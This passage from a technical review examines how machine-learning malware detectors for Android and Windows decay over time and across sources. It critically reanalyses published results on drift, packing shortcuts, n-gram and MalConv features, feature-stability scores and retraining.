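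The share of malware in the benchmark also changes, from 40% in the 2013 training year to 62% in 2020 and 1.3% in 2025 (612 malicious apps and 48,010 benign ones). A detector that caught 90% of malware and wrongly flagged 5% of benign apps would have an F1 of 93% on the 2020 apps and 31% on the 2025 apps.

This explains only some of the low F1 scores for 2018–25. Even if the static network had scored zero in both 2024 and 2025, its average over the other six years would be 37.6%, still below its 43.1% for 2016–17. The share of malware also can't explain the first big drop, because that share was 44% in 2016 and 29% in 2017, not far from the training share.

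### Comparing and combining the inputs

Static features perform best on the latest apps. LightGBM's AUC for 2018–25 is 84.0% with static features, 76.4% with graph features and 65.1% with dynamic ones. Dambra and colleagues found dynamic features better for detecting new Windows families, but that advantage does not carry over to this Android test.

Kamol and colleagues conclude that combining inputs helps over long periods. LightGBM's F1 for 2018–25 rises from 35.7% with static features to 47.9% with combined inputs, and the transformer's rises from 28.9% to 43.4%. But LightGBM's AUC falls from 84.0% to 79.1%, and the transformer's falls from 82.4% to 69.2%. The combined models therefore rank the apps less well, and their higher F1 may come from a threshold that suits the later apps better.

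The group also used the test results to choose the best of several methods for combining features, separately for each model and period. For LightGBM in 2018–25, the best method joined static and graph features. Training a separate model on each feature type and combining their outputs gave an F1 of 31.9%, worse than static features alone.

LAMDA, an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers, is larger, with 1,008,381 apps over 12 years. It has mainly static features, so researchers can't use it to test whether behaviour or program structure ages differently. They can with McNdroid, but it keeps only apps for which all three extractions succeeded, which cut the collection from about 1.5 million apps. It therefore leaves out apps that crash in a sandbox or resist analysis, and these may be harder to classify.

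### Windows detectors over weeks and months

The recent Windows tests cover much shorter periods. Joyce and colleagues trained LightGBM on the first 52 weeks of EMBER2024 and tested it on the next 12. It caught 94.5% of malware at a 1% false positive rate, with an AUC above 99%. These figures include some Android, Linux and PDF files; for Windows programs alone, the AUC was 99.8%.

Joyce and colleagues take this as evidence that the features resist drift over short periods. But they give no score on held-out files from the training year, so the size of any decay is unknown. They also removed near-duplicates only within each week, so a test file can still have a near-copy from an earlier week in the training set.

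EMBER2024 includes a set of 6,315 malicious files that antivirus products on VirusTotal detected only in later scans. The table compares this set with the ordinary test malware and with malware from 75 families absent from the training data. All three tests use the same 303,000 benign files. PR AUC summarises precision over all levels of recall, and random guessing gives a PR AUC equal to the share of malware in the test set.

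| Malware in the test | Malicious files | AUC | PR AUC | PR AUC from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 303,000 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 50% |
| New families | 2,709 | not given | 89.9% | 0.9% |
| Missed at first by antivirus | 6,315 | 95.4% | 57.2% | 2.0% |

The smaller share of malware explains part of the drop in PR AUC but none of the drop in AUC. That drop in AUC means the chance that a malicious file ranks below a benign one rises from about 0.3% to 4.6%.

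The new families were easier to detect than the initially missed malware, even though they made up a smaller share of their test set. In this collection, whatever had hidden the initially missed files from antivirus products was a bigger problem for the detector than a family being new to it. The initially missed files come from all 64 weeks, including the training year, so age is not the main reason they are hard to detect.

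Karbab (2026), in *AsmRAG*, tested Windows detectors over a longer period. The training files date from before June 2022, and the test files run from June 2023 to December 2024, in four groups ordered by date. The table gives F1 scores for decision trees trained on EMBER features, a network that treats each file as an image, and AsmRAG. AsmRAG uses a language model to turn each function in a program into a list of numbers, then looks for similar functions in known malware.

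| Test files | Trees on EMBER features | Image network | AsmRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jun–Sep 2023 | 0.948 | 0.932 | 0.968 |
| Oct 2023–Jan 2024 | 0.936 | 0.921 | 0.963 |
| Feb–May 2024 | 0.922 | 0.913 | 0.957 |
| Jun–Dec 2024 | 0.905 | 0.898 | 0.951 |

The EMBER model loses 4.3 points from the first group to the last. This figure does not include any loss during the year before the first group, because Karbab gives no score on held-out files from the training period.

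The test is also easier than real use in other ways. It covers only 17 malware families and leaves out packed files. The goodware comes from clean Windows installations and software repositories, so a detector could keep recognising Microsoft's files in every period, as the Group A models did.

### Can the Windows and Android figures be compared?

The tests that found a loss of four points on Windows and more than sixty on Android also differ in length, features, families and the share of malware, so the platform alone may not explain the gap. Windows detectors can lose much more when the source of the files changes as well as the date, as when the trees in *EXE-Bench* fell from an F1 of 0.99 to 0.78. Results also vary widely within one platform. Chow and colleagues found striking differences between two Android datasets from the same years.

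Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) provide a fairer comparison in *ADAPT*, testing the same types of model on five datasets. The table shows their multilayer network's average rates over the test period, in percent, first without retraining and then with monthly retraining on true labels.

| Test files | Share of malware | Malware missed | Missed with retraining | Goodware flagged | Flagged with retraining |
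|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android, DREBIN features, 2020–21 | 3.9 | 69.8 | 33.1 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Android, APIGraph features, 2013–18 | 7.4 | 49.9 | 14.4 | 1.67 | 0.45 |
| Windows, BODMAS, 2020 | 45.9 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Windows, EMBER, 2018 | 52.8 | 17.1 | 14.2 | 5.66 | 5.16 |
| PDF, 2012 | 13.0 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Detectors trained on the two Android datasets went out of date faster than those trained on the Windows ones. Retraining cuts the share of malware missed by more than 35 percentage points on both Android datasets, but by at most 3 points on the Windows ones. This difference doesn't depend on the proportion of malware in the test set. Test length alone doesn't explain it either, since the first Android test lasts 18 months and the Windows EMBER test lasts 11.

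That doesn't prove that Android malware itself changes faster. The two platforms' features are very different, and DREBIN's specific strings may become outdated faster than EMBER's general measurements. The training sets for the first Android dataset and BODMAS each contain around 24,000 files, but malware makes up 9% of the Android set and 45% of the BODMAS set. A network trained mostly on goodware is likely to classify unfamiliar files as benign.

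EMBER2024 comes closest to testing the platforms under the same conditions, with one collection method, one labelling rule and the same 64 weeks. Joyce and colleagues trained a separate LightGBM model for each platform, and the AUC was 98.7% for Android apps and 99.8% for Windows programs. The Android model was therefore about seven times as likely to score a random benign file above a random malicious one. But it had less than a tenth as many training files and used only the features that work for any file format.

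### New families and changing ones

The malware in McNdroid changed greatly between 2016 and 2017. The table shows the share of each year's malicious apps that belong to four families. Dowgin, Kuguo and Airpush were large families in the 2013 training data, while Dnotua was almost absent from it. The last column shows "singletons", apps that the labelling tool did not group with any others.

| Year | Dowgin, Kuguo and Airpush | Dnotua | Singletons |
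|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 46% | 0% | 4% |
| 2014 | 52% | 0% | 5% |
| 2016 | 28% | 0% | 15% |
| 2017 | 6% | 18% | 45% |
| 2018 | 4% | 15% | 56% |
| 2021 | 1% | 0% | 79% |

Many malware families in the 2016 files would have been in the training data of a detector trained on 2013 apps, but very few of those in the 2017 files would have been. This fits the two F1 scores inferred above, 73% for 2016 and 13% for 2017. The singletons are harder to interpret because some may be rare malware, while others may have antivirus names too generic to identify a family.

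Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, tested how particular malware families contribute to decay on the Transcendent dataset. They trained a linear model with DREBIN's features on apps from the first six months of 2014. For each later month, they trained a second model with half of that month's apps added, and tested both models on the other half. When the second model did much better, they checked which families it caught that the first had missed. To keep the analysis manageable, they limited the malware to the five largest families.

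The two models differed most in three separate months of the test. Airpush accounted for the difference in the first of these months, and Airpush and Dnotua together accounted for it in the other two. Dnotua first appeared in month 31 of the test, around January 2017, which matches its rise in McNdroid. But both datasets come from AndroZoo, so the match may partly reflect what the archive collected.

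Adding six months of Dnotua apps to the original training set greatly improved detection throughout the test period. Chow and colleagues conclude that these two families caused most of the decay. But the added apps came from the test period, so the detector improved partly by recognising apps it had trained on.

They also measured change within families by training a detector on goodware and the early apps of a single family, then testing it on that family's later apps.

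| Family | Later apps detected |
|---|---|
| Revmob | 100.0% |
| Dnotua | 98.7% |
| Dowgin | 84.0% |
| Airpush | 51.4% |
| Kuguo | 36.8% |

Revmob and Dnotua hardly changed in ways that affected detection, so Dnotua was a problem only because it was new. Airpush was in the original training data but changed enough that a detector missed almost half of its later apps. A detector trained on early Dowgin apps caught 93.7% of Kuguo apps, far more than one trained on Kuguo itself. Later Kuguo apps evidently resembled early Dowgin apps, so a detector trained on both families would have missed fewer of the Kuguo apps.

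Windows families change too, and not always because their authors want to avoid detection. Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, describe three kinds of change:

- Natural evolution happens when authors fix bugs, add functions or adapt the program to another system.
- Environmental evolution comes from new compilers and libraries.
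- Polymorphic evolution comes from packing, encryption and other ways of disguising a file.

Kalný and colleagues trained small decision trees on successive periods of EMBER2024 and measured how much the trees' rules changed. With two-month periods and one measure of change, larger rule changes tended to come with larger drops in accuracy for every pair of families they compared. Other measures and periods gave less consistent results. Kalný and colleagues also cite a 2012 study that found no significant drift within the families it examined, though it covered few families and only static features.

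New Windows families aren't always hard to detect either. Alam and colleagues updated boosted trees monthly without new labels and tested them on the most common unseen families in each month of the 2018 EMBER data. The trees misclassified between 6.6% and 9.8% of this malware as goodware. They usually assigned the rest to a known malware family, which still flags the file as malware.

### Why misses rise more than false alarms

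For the network on the first Android dataset, retraining cut missed malware by 36.7 percentage points and false alarms by only 0.04, so most of the damage from ageing was in missed malware. On APIGraph, misses fell by 35.5 points and false alarms by 1.2. This difference is partly because false alarms started from a much lower rate, and in relative terms both fell by about 70%.

The usual explanation is that malware authors try to avoid detection and ordinary developers don't. Alam and colleagues express this idea as a mathematical bound, which they adapted from earlier work on gradual change. Let ρₘ be the distance that malware moves in feature space, ρ_b the distance that goodware moves, and R the largest allowed length of a linear model's weight vector. Then

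malware error after the shift ≤ Lₘ / (1 − ρₘR)

goodware error after the shift ≤ L_b / (1 − ρ_bR)

Lₘ and L_b are the model's average losses on each class before the shift. The loss is the ramp loss, which is 1 minus a file's margin, limited to between 0 and 1. The margin is how far the file's score is on the correct side of the threshold.

The proof is short if no malicious file moves further than ρₘ, because a file's score can then change by at most ρₘR. The model can misclassify the file after the move only if its margin was at most ρₘR before, so its loss was already at least 1 − ρₘR. The share of such files is at most the average loss divided by 1 − ρₘR. The same argument works for goodware. Both bounds require ρR to be less than 1.

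For example, if both classes start with a loss of 2%, ρₘR is 0.8 and ρ_bR is 0.2, error can rise to 10% for malware but only 2.5% for goodware.

The bound shows that more movement allows more errors, but not that the errors will happen. It also doesn't show that malware moves further than goodware, which Alam and colleagues assume. Their evidence is that their models are less confident about malware than about goodware in later months, but the lower confidence could also be because only about 9% of the training apps were malicious.

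Kamol and colleagues found instead that goodware changed more than malware, especially in its call graphs. They compared the distribution of every feature in each year with its distribution in 2013, separately for malware and goodware. Goodware probably changed more because developers adopted new Android functions and libraries.

A large change in goodware may cause few errors if it moves the apps away from the decision boundary or along it. Chow and colleagues tested the effect of such changes by training a third model on the current month's malware but not its goodware. It performed almost as well as the model trained on both, so the changes in goodware had little effect on detection between 2014 and 2018.

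The choice of input features may matter more over a longer period. Kamol and colleagues trained three boosted-tree models on 2013 apps, each with a different kind of input. In 2024 and 2025, the model with dynamic features disagreed with the other two on about 30% of apps. Nearly all apps from those years are benign, so in most of these cases either the dynamic model or both of the others must have raised a false alarm.

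### What fresh labels restore

Retraining on newer files shows how much of the decay was transfer loss. Kamol and colleagues tested this by training on apps from 2013 alone and then on training apps from every year. The table gives the average F1 over all the yearly test sets, in percent.

| Input | Trained on 2013 | Trained on all years |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 42.0 | 91.4 |
| Graph | 27.6 | 89.3 |
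| Dynamic | 39.5 | 75.6 |
| Combined | 43.2 | 89.2 |

Graph features had the lowest average after training on 2013 data but nearly matched static features after training on all years. They still contained the information needed to detect later malware, but the patterns learned from the 2013 data no longer applied. Dynamic features recovered less, so some of their weakness is not due to age.

These scores are higher than could be expected from a deployed detector, because the training and test apps come from the same years. The full training set is also about nine times as large as the 2013 set. Old data remained useful. A detector updated each year only on that year's apps ended with an average F1 of 31.8% on static features, because it had forgotten much of what it learned earlier.

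Tests are more realistic when the detector is updated regularly with a limited number of labels. HCC, the deep network that also learns from family labels, can choose which apps an analyst should label each month. With static features and 50 labels a month, it had an F1 of 77.5% in 2016–17 and 61.7% in 2018–25. With 400 labels a month, it had 87.0% and 70.5%. Another method, CADE, also with 400 labels, scored only 20.6% in the later period, lower than the static network that was never retrained. Performance evidently depends on which apps are labelled and how the model learns from them, as well as on the number of labels.

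Alam and colleagues' tests support the same conclusion. Monthly retraining with true labels raised the network's F1 from 40.9% to 74.6% on the first Android dataset and from 57.0% to 89.0% on APIGraph. These scores are not upper limits. On the first dataset, boosted trees retrained with all the labels reached 68.3%, while trees given labels for only the 50 most uncertain apps each month reached 81.3%. Extra labels should not make a detector that much worse, so the difference probably comes from the models' settings, and better settings might have recovered more of the loss.

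ADAPT itself tries to recover some of the loss without new labels. Each month, the current model labels the new files on which it is confident, and then trains on them. It uses separate confidence thresholds for the two classes. On APIGraph, the starting thresholds were between 0.96 and 0.98 for goodware but only 0.63 to 0.70 for malware, because changed malware often gets a low score. After each month, ADAPT moves a threshold τ towards the model's average confidence μ for that class:

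new threshold = λμ + (1 − λ)τ

where λ controls the size of the adjustment. The method also adds altered copies and mixtures of training files, partly to make the model less overconfident.

For the network on APIGraph, this raised F1 from 57.0% to 76.8%, about 60% of the improvement from using true labels. On the other Android dataset, it gave less than 30% of the improvement from true labels. This approach risks training the model on its own mistakes. On APIGraph, mislabelled goodware built up over time, especially after four years, and the boosted trees' false alarm rate was 2.26% with updates, compared with 0.97% without them.

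## Which features carry over to other sources and later years

A detector keeps working on new files only if the properties it relies on still separate malware from goodware in those files. A linear model's learned weights show which properties it uses, but for a deep network, researchers have to trace a verdict back to the bytes that led to it, with less reliable methods.

### What byte n-grams match

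Raff and colleagues inspected the 6-grams that their linear models selected from Group B, the antivirus company's files. Lasso kept thirteen of these under the strongest penalty. Several were pieces of KERNEL32.DLL, the name of a core Windows library, or of function names beginning with "GetProc". Such names appear in a program's import table.

A single 6-gram is hard to interpret, so the group joined selected 6-grams that touched or overlapped in a file. They called each joined sequence a string if more than half of its bytes were printable characters, and simple if its hexadecimal form used at most two different characters.

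| Kind of sequence | Share of all sequences | Share of distinct sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Strings | 16.8% | 20.6% |
| Simple | 43.0% | 26.8% |
| Other | 40.2% | 52.7% |

Most of the strings were names of imported functions, libraries or file sections such as .text. Most of the simple sequences were padding made of interleaved 00 and FF bytes, sometimes more than a thousand bytes long. Padding is common in both classes, and the group believes that many of these sequences come from overfitting and act as noise on new files. The group could not explain the remaining 40%. Some of it made no sense as code when disassembled, and one sequence was a signature that ClamAV uses.

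Raff and colleagues write in the MalConv paper that n-grams got almost all their information from the header. These counts don't establish that, because 40% of the sequences are unexplained.

Strings alone do not always match the n-gram models. The researchers trained a Lasso model on whole strings of at least four characters. When trained on Group A, it was as accurate as the n-gram models on both test sets. When trained on Group B, it did better than them in cross-validation but worse on both test sets. N-grams therefore seem to capture something more that carries over, perhaps information outside the strings or fragments of strings that stay the same when the rest of the string changes.

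The models also did better with common n-grams. The group tried several ways of choosing the 200,000 candidate 6-grams for the Group B models. Taking the most common ones gave 96.6% in cross-validation, while a measure that favours n-grams found in only one class gave 77.2% or 85.0%, depending on its settings. Most sequences that occur only in malware are too rare to help classify new files. Favouring common n-grams pushes the models towards imports, headers and padding, which recur in almost every program.

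### Which parts of a Windows file transfer

In *What Can N-Grams Learn for Malware Detection?*, Zak, Raff and Nicholas trained four models on Group B, each with 6-grams from only one part of a file, and compared them with the model for whole files. The table gives balanced accuracy and AUC in percent, and recall for Open Malware.

| 6-grams from | Accuracy, B | Accuracy, A | AUC, B | AUC, A | Open Malware |
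|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Header | 87.7 | 76.4 | 95.6 | 98.2 | 53.9 |
| Imports | 88.7 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 92.9 | 74.3 |
| Code | 88.1 | 80.5 | 95.2 | 94.6 | 60.7 |
| Data | 84.4 | 69.6 | 92.9 | 94.9 | 52.7 |
| Whole file | 92.5 | 87.0 | 97.9 | 98.4 | 81.2 |

The imports model loses 4.9 points of accuracy, the least of the four parts. The header model loses 11.3 points, yet it ranks the Group A files better than any other single part. Its threshold is probably the problem, because it misses much of the malware but raises few false alarms. A vendor with some labelled files from the new source could adjust the threshold and might then prefer the header model. A vendor without any would do better with imports.

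Zak and colleagues also combined the four models' predictions. The best combination reached 83.6% accuracy on Group A, no better than imports alone, and they concluded that the code n-grams mostly duplicate information from the imports and header. However, the combination's AUC on Group A was only 81.6%, while each of the four models scored above 92% on its own. An AUC so low and so close to the accuracy suggests that the combining step discarded most of the ranking information, so it may not have been a fair test of what the code adds.

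Disassembly might help because it turns bytes into named instructions, which are closer to what the program does. Zak and colleagues tried this too, again training on Group B.

| Features from the code | Accuracy, B | Accuracy, A | AUC, B | AUC, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte 6-grams | 88.1 | 80.5 | 95.2 | 94.6 |
| Instruction names, in threes | 77.8 | 66.7 | 88.6 | 40.6 |
| The same, with the first opcode byte | 80.1 | 65.8 | 91.3 | 68.3 |
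| Names and operand types, in pairs | 76.8 | 68.1 | 87.3 | 44.2 |
| The same, with the first opcode byte | 80.4 | 70.8 | 90.9 | 73.7 |

Classifiers using instruction names ranked the Group A files worse than guessing would. One reason is that a name can stand for several machine codes. The comparison instruction cmp, for example, can begin with any of nine byte values, depending on its arguments. Adding the first byte of the code (the opcode) raised AUC on Group A by at least 25 points in every version, but classifiers using raw bytes still did far better.

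The exact opcode is weak evidence of a program's purpose. It may partly reflect how the compiler selects instructions. If so, some of the information that transfers is about how developers build software. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the group had to leave out files that would not disassemble.

### What MalConv's activation maps can show

MalConv uses max-pooling, so the output of each of its 128 filters comes from a single 500-byte window. Raff and colleagues find each filter's window and use the sign of its contribution to mark it as evidence for malware or for goodware. This gives a sparse class activation map, with at most 128 marked windows in a file that may have thousands. They then use a PE parser to identify the part of the file each window falls in.

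They mapped 224 files chosen at random from the Group A test set. The table gives the share of marked windows in each part.

| Part of the file | Evidence for malware | Evidence for goodware |
|---|---|---|
| Header | 60.5% | 58.0% |
| Code (.text and CODE) | 13.3% | 15.1% |
| Data (.data and .rdata) | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| UPX1, left by the UPX packer | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Relocation table | 0.8% | 0.4% |
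| Resources and everything else | 18.7% | 20.0% |

Raff and colleagues conclude that MalConv uses a wider range of information than n-grams do. The map shows that the network responds to more than the header. But it shows only the location of the evidence, and a window in the header can contain a date, a section name and several sizes. Counting windows also gives weak and strong contributions the same weight.

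The counts also add up to 45,522 windows, but 224 files with at most 128 windows each can supply only 28,672. Some windows must therefore be counted more than once, perhaps because the same window counts for both classes. Raff and colleagues take the similar shares in the UPX1 row as a hint that MalConv did not treat all packed files as malicious. That hint is much weaker if the two columns contain many of the same windows.

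Changing the bytes in a marked window and checking whether the verdict changes would test the map directly. But even an accurate map could not show that a feature will work on other files. For a Group A model, it would highlight "Microsoft Corporation", a feature that fails on other software.

Another analysis of MalConv reached a different result. According to Coull and Gardner (2019), in *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification*, Demetrio and colleagues found that nearly all of MalConv's most influential activations were in the header and that few had a clear meaning. This could be consistent with the table if the windows outside the header are numerous but have little influence.

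### What a deeper byte network uses

Coull and Gardner studied a network with five convolutional layers, compared with MalConv's one. It takes only the first 100 KB of each file, and the filters in its first layer are 11 bytes wide. They found that these filters respond mainly to text, especially import names, and to common instruction sequences, such as several "push" instructions followed by a "call". Programs use that sequence to pass arguments to a function.

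To find out which bytes affect the final score, they used a method called GradientSHAP. It compares a file x with many other files x′ and estimates the contribution of input i as

φᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

where f is the network's score and the derivative is taken at random points between x′ and x. A positive value pushes the score towards malware. Because byte values have no natural order, Coull and Gardner applied the method to the numbers in the embedding and added up the results for each byte.

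They ran this on six files from the NotPetya, WannaCry and BadRabbit ransomware. Signs of malware included a checksum of zero, a missing digital signature, import names and the tables of a second program hidden inside the file. Instruction sequences, which were prominent in the first layer, were not among the features that affected the final score.

The network treated the Rich header, a block of data that only Microsoft's linker adds, as one sign of goodware. It had apparently learned to detect Microsoft's build tools. This is useful because a fair amount of malware is built with other tools, such as Delphi. That association could be weaker in another collection, and a harmless Delphi program would lack this sign of goodware. Six files from three ransomware families are also too few to show what the network usually relies on.

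Coull and Gardner trained three versions of a deep malware classifier and tested them on 16.55 million files from June to August 2018. One version used dropout, a regularisation method that randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

| Training files | Dates | Share of malware | Dropout | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.27 million | July to November 2016 | 50% | no | 0.943 | 0.98 |
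| 15.62 million | July 2015 to July 2017 | 20% | no | 0.919 | 0.96 |
| 15.62 million | July 2015 to July 2017 | 20% | yes | 0.869 | 0.87 |

The version with dropout used its filters more evenly across malware and goodware but was much worse at ranking later files, so features that apply to both classes do not necessarily carry over to later years. Coull and Gardner suggest that a bias towards signs of malware may help with later files.

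The smallest training set gave the best result even though it ended 19 months before the test. Its even mix of malware and goodware matched the test set, which may account for part of its higher F1. These scores cannot show decay because there is no score on files from the training period to compare them with. The test does not cover a new source either, since VirusTotal and ReversingLabs supplied both the training and test files.

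### Packing as a test case

Packing leaves its own traces in a file, such as high entropy and a changed import table. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) notes that a model can easily learn "packed means malicious", because most of the packed files in the training data were malicious. The paper tests for this by packing both malicious and benign test files with UPX. Packing leaves a program's behaviour unchanged, so a detector that starts flagging the benign files has learned to treat packing itself as malicious.

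The accuracy of flagging every packed file as malware depends on the collection. In *When Malware is Packin’ Heat*, Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020) examined three years of files from a security company and found that about 75% of the malware was packed, along with as much as 50% of the goodware in some quarters. At those rates, the rule would have a balanced accuracy of 62.5%, compared with 100% on a training set where all the malware and none of the goodware was packed.

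The group built two datasets to separate packing from maliciousness. The first has 50,724 programs found in circulation: 33,681 packed malicious files, 12,647 packed benign ones and 4,396 unpacked benign ones. For the second, they ran these programs through nine existing packers and one of their own, which gave 341,444 packed files. From each file they extracted 56,543 static features, including header fields, imports, strings, and n-grams of bytes and instructions. The published results are for random forests, but the group reports similar findings for MalConv and support vector machines.

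| Training files | Test files | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Packed malware, unpacked goodware | packed goodware | 23.4% flagged |
| Every packer except tElock | files packed with tElock | 43.7% of goodware flagged |
| Every packer except PECompact | files packed with PECompact | 47.5% of goodware flagged |
| Every packer except kkrunchy | files packed with kkrunchy | 83.1% of goodware flagged |
| All nine existing packers | packed malware in circulation | 42.0% missed |

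In another test, one set of packers appeared only on goodware and a different set only on malware. The classifier then classified files by their packer, regardless of their contents. The test had the same design as the Android market experiment, with packers in place of app stores.

Packed files still contain some useful information. When the training set included enough packed goodware, with the packers evenly represented, false positives and false negatives both stayed fairly low. Many packers leave parts of the original file intact, such as the headers of compressed archives in its resources. These parts help to separate malware from goodware but don't necessarily describe malicious behaviour. The group's own packer encrypts the whole program and leaves no such parts, and the classifier could not tell malware from goodware packed with it.

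This may explain why Dambra and colleagues found no strong link between common packers and errors in their static models. Their malware came from a live feed, so its packers were probably typical of the time. They warn that newer protection tools could target static models specifically.

The rule can also affect the labels. Aghakhani and colleagues packed 613 harmless programs from Windows 10 with Themida, a commercial packer, and sent them to VirusTotal. More than ten antivirus products flagged 564 of them. Most labelling rules that researchers use would therefore have recorded these files as malware. A detector that had learned to flag Themida would appear correct on a test set labelled in the same way.

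### The next shortcut after packing

Adding packed goodware removes one shortcut but can leave others. Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, tested this on Aghakhani and colleagues' files from circulation. They made six training mixes of 8,792 files each, half of them packed malware. The share of goodware that was packed rose from 0% in the first mix to 100% in the last. They trained TabNet, a deep network for tables of features, five times on each mix.

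They explained the network with TRUSTEE, which trains a small decision tree to imitate a model's verdicts and ranks the tree's features. With no packed goodware, the top feature in four of the five runs was the text "QQSV". These letters are the bytes of four consecutive "push" instructions, read as text, that Microsoft's compiler often produces. They appeared in 69% of the unpacked goodware but about 8% of the packed malware, because packing hides the code.

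Once the mix included packed goodware, the top features were mostly n-grams from the certificates in digital signatures. With 40% of the goodware packed, one of these n-grams occurred in 67% of packed goodware, 61% of unpacked goodware and 4% of malware. Certificate n-grams stayed at the top even when every file was packed. Boosted trees trained on the same mixes used much the same features.

A digital signature is better evidence than the patterns a compiler leaves in a file, since a publisher has to obtain a certificate. It could still cause errors when a detector is used on small developers' unsigned programs. Mohammed and Zhang didn't test the trained models on another collection, so it is unknown how much relying on certificates would reduce accuracy there.

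They also trained boosted trees on EMBER and found that a single feature had an importance of 1.0 in two of three runs. In one run, the feature was whether the program imports GetDC, a drawing function. They interpret this as heavy dependence on one feature at a time, but the explanation probably failed in those runs. An importance of 1.0 means that the imitation tree uses no other feature, and a tree that simple could hardly reproduce a classifier with more than 95% accuracy.

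### A vocabulary that lasts longer than its weights

Over time, a detector can fail because new files contain things its features don't cover, or because the features it has no longer mean the same. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Is It Overkill?*, separated these causes. They used about 311,000 Android apps from 2015 to 2021, one in ten of them malicious, with DREBIN's features and a network with one hidden layer. A linear model picked the 20,000 most useful features. They then compared three detectors:

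- The first learned from the first three months of 2015 and never changed.
- The second kept the 20,000 features chosen in those months, but the group retrained it every month on the latest three months of apps.
- The third also had monthly retraining, with a new choice of 20,000 features each time.

The first detector got worse over time, as expected. The other two kept high F1 scores, and their curves almost overlapped for nearly seven years. In the later years, the detector with the old features was slightly ahead. The result held with 10,000 or 50,000 features, with half or a quarter of the training data, and with two kinds of linear model.

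This was true even though apps had changed. The number of distinct features seen since the start grew from about 100,000 to 3.6 million. By the end of 2021, only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 features still occurred in any recent app. The updated list for the same months shared 644 features with the original list.

So a tenth of the old vocabulary was enough, provided the network learned new weights for it. Chen and colleagues found that the surviving features had a higher average importance from the start (0.054, against 0.032 for those that disappeared). They don't list the surviving features by type, but permissions and standard Android functions seem more likely to last than server addresses, which operators can change at will.

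The group checked whether the new features were substitutes for the old ones. The average correlation between newly selected and discarded features was 0.002, which the group took as evidence that they were not. This test is weak because the average covers millions of pairs, so it would be close to zero even if every discarded feature had one close substitute.

Updating the list of strings also made little difference on Windows. Chen and colleagues trained boosted trees on EMBER files from 2017 and 2018, a period in which the number of distinct strings, mostly import and export names, grew from 4.4 million to 20.7 million. With monthly retraining and the string list from early 2017, F1 was still 0.93 in the last month. EMBER hashes all strings into a fixed number of slots, which may have helped.

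McNdroid supports the same conclusion over a longer period, since its list of static features from 2013 still worked well after training on all years.

All of these retrained detectors had correct labels for every training file. Chen and colleagues also tested DroidEvolver, which updates itself using its own predictions as labels. Adding new features helped when it used those labels, with F1 only about 0.6 to 0.7, but made almost no difference when it used true labels, with F1 above 0.8. New features may therefore matter more to a vendor whose labels are unreliable.

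### Measuring whether associations hold

If the weights are what ages, it would help to measure how many features keep their link to malware or goodware. Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, propose such a score. For each feature j, they calculate the AUC it would have as a detector by itself, and the p-value of a Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test for a difference between the classes. The feature's indicator is

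aⱼ = sign(2·AUCⱼ − 1) if p < 0.05, and 0 otherwise

This gives +1 for a feature associated with malware, −1 for one associated with goodware and 0 if there is no clear association. With one indicator from the training files and another from the next batch of test files, the stability score over d features is

β = (1/d) · Σ ( aⱼ,train · aⱼ,test − 1[ |aⱼ,train| + |aⱼ,test| = 1 ] )

where the last term is 1 if exactly one of the two indicators is zero. A feature adds 1 if its association stays the same, and subtracts 1 if the association reverses, disappears or newly appears. It adds nothing if it had no association in either period. With four features, one stable, one reversed, one that lost its association and one that never had any, β is (1 − 1 − 1 + 0)/4, or −0.25.

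Minnei and colleagues calculated β for random forests on quarterly batches of Android apps and monthly batches of EMBER files. They compared four ways of updating the detector, from no retraining to retraining on every label, and measured F1 at a 1% false positive rate.

| Files | F1, never retrained | F1, retrained on all labels | Correlation of β with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 78.1% | 86.1% | 0.58 |
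| Windows (EMBER) | 66.3% | 91.4% | 0.72 |

Detectors did better when more of their features kept their associations. The correlations correspond to about a third of the variation in F1 on Android and half on Windows. Some of this correlation comes from pooling the four methods, because detectors without retraining have both a low β and a low F1. The published dates of the Android training and test apps also overlap, so the measured loss on that dataset may be too small.

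The score is fairly crude. A reversed association lowers it by the same amount as a lost one, though a reversal should harm a detector more. With tens of thousands of files, even a tiny difference between the classes passes the significance test and counts as much as a large one. Calculating β also requires labels for the new files, and anyone with those labels can measure F1 directly, so the score is more useful for explaining a decline than for predicting one.

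### Do semantic or invariant features transfer better?

Semantic features describe what code does rather than how it is written. They should stay useful longer, because an attacker can rename a function or switch libraries more easily than give up stealing data, but the results so far are mixed.

APIGraph, the method behind the Android dataset of the same name, groups related API calls so that a classifier can treat a new call like a familiar one. Chen and colleagues say it aims for a feature space that needs updating less often. In their own results, though, a vocabulary from 2015 works as well as a new one when the classifier is retrained every month with good labels, so grouping could bring only a limited gain to a vendor who retrains this way. It could still help between retrainings, when the weights are fixed and a new call would otherwise be ignored.

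The evidence for retrieving similar code is more encouraging. The F1 score of Karbab's AsmRAG fell less than half as much over time as that of decision trees using EMBER features. But the test excluded packed files, which would be much harder because disassembly cannot recover code that is still encrypted.

In Tran and colleagues' Android experiments, networks performed clearly better when given language-model summaries of code combined with facts about each function, though the summaries may account for only part of the gains. Even the best of these networks was about 33 points less accurate on the shifted set than on the source.

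Higher-level features do not necessarily transfer better. Zak and colleagues built n-grams from instruction names instead of raw bytes, which discarded information that the byte models had used successfully on Group A.

Invariant training keeps the same features but changes what the model learns from them. It divides the training data into environments and trains the model to rely on relations that hold in all of them. The environments can be different machines or, for temporal invariance, successive periods such as years. The closest result here comes from Kaya and colleagues, whose invariant learning across two sandboxes barely improved detection on endpoints.

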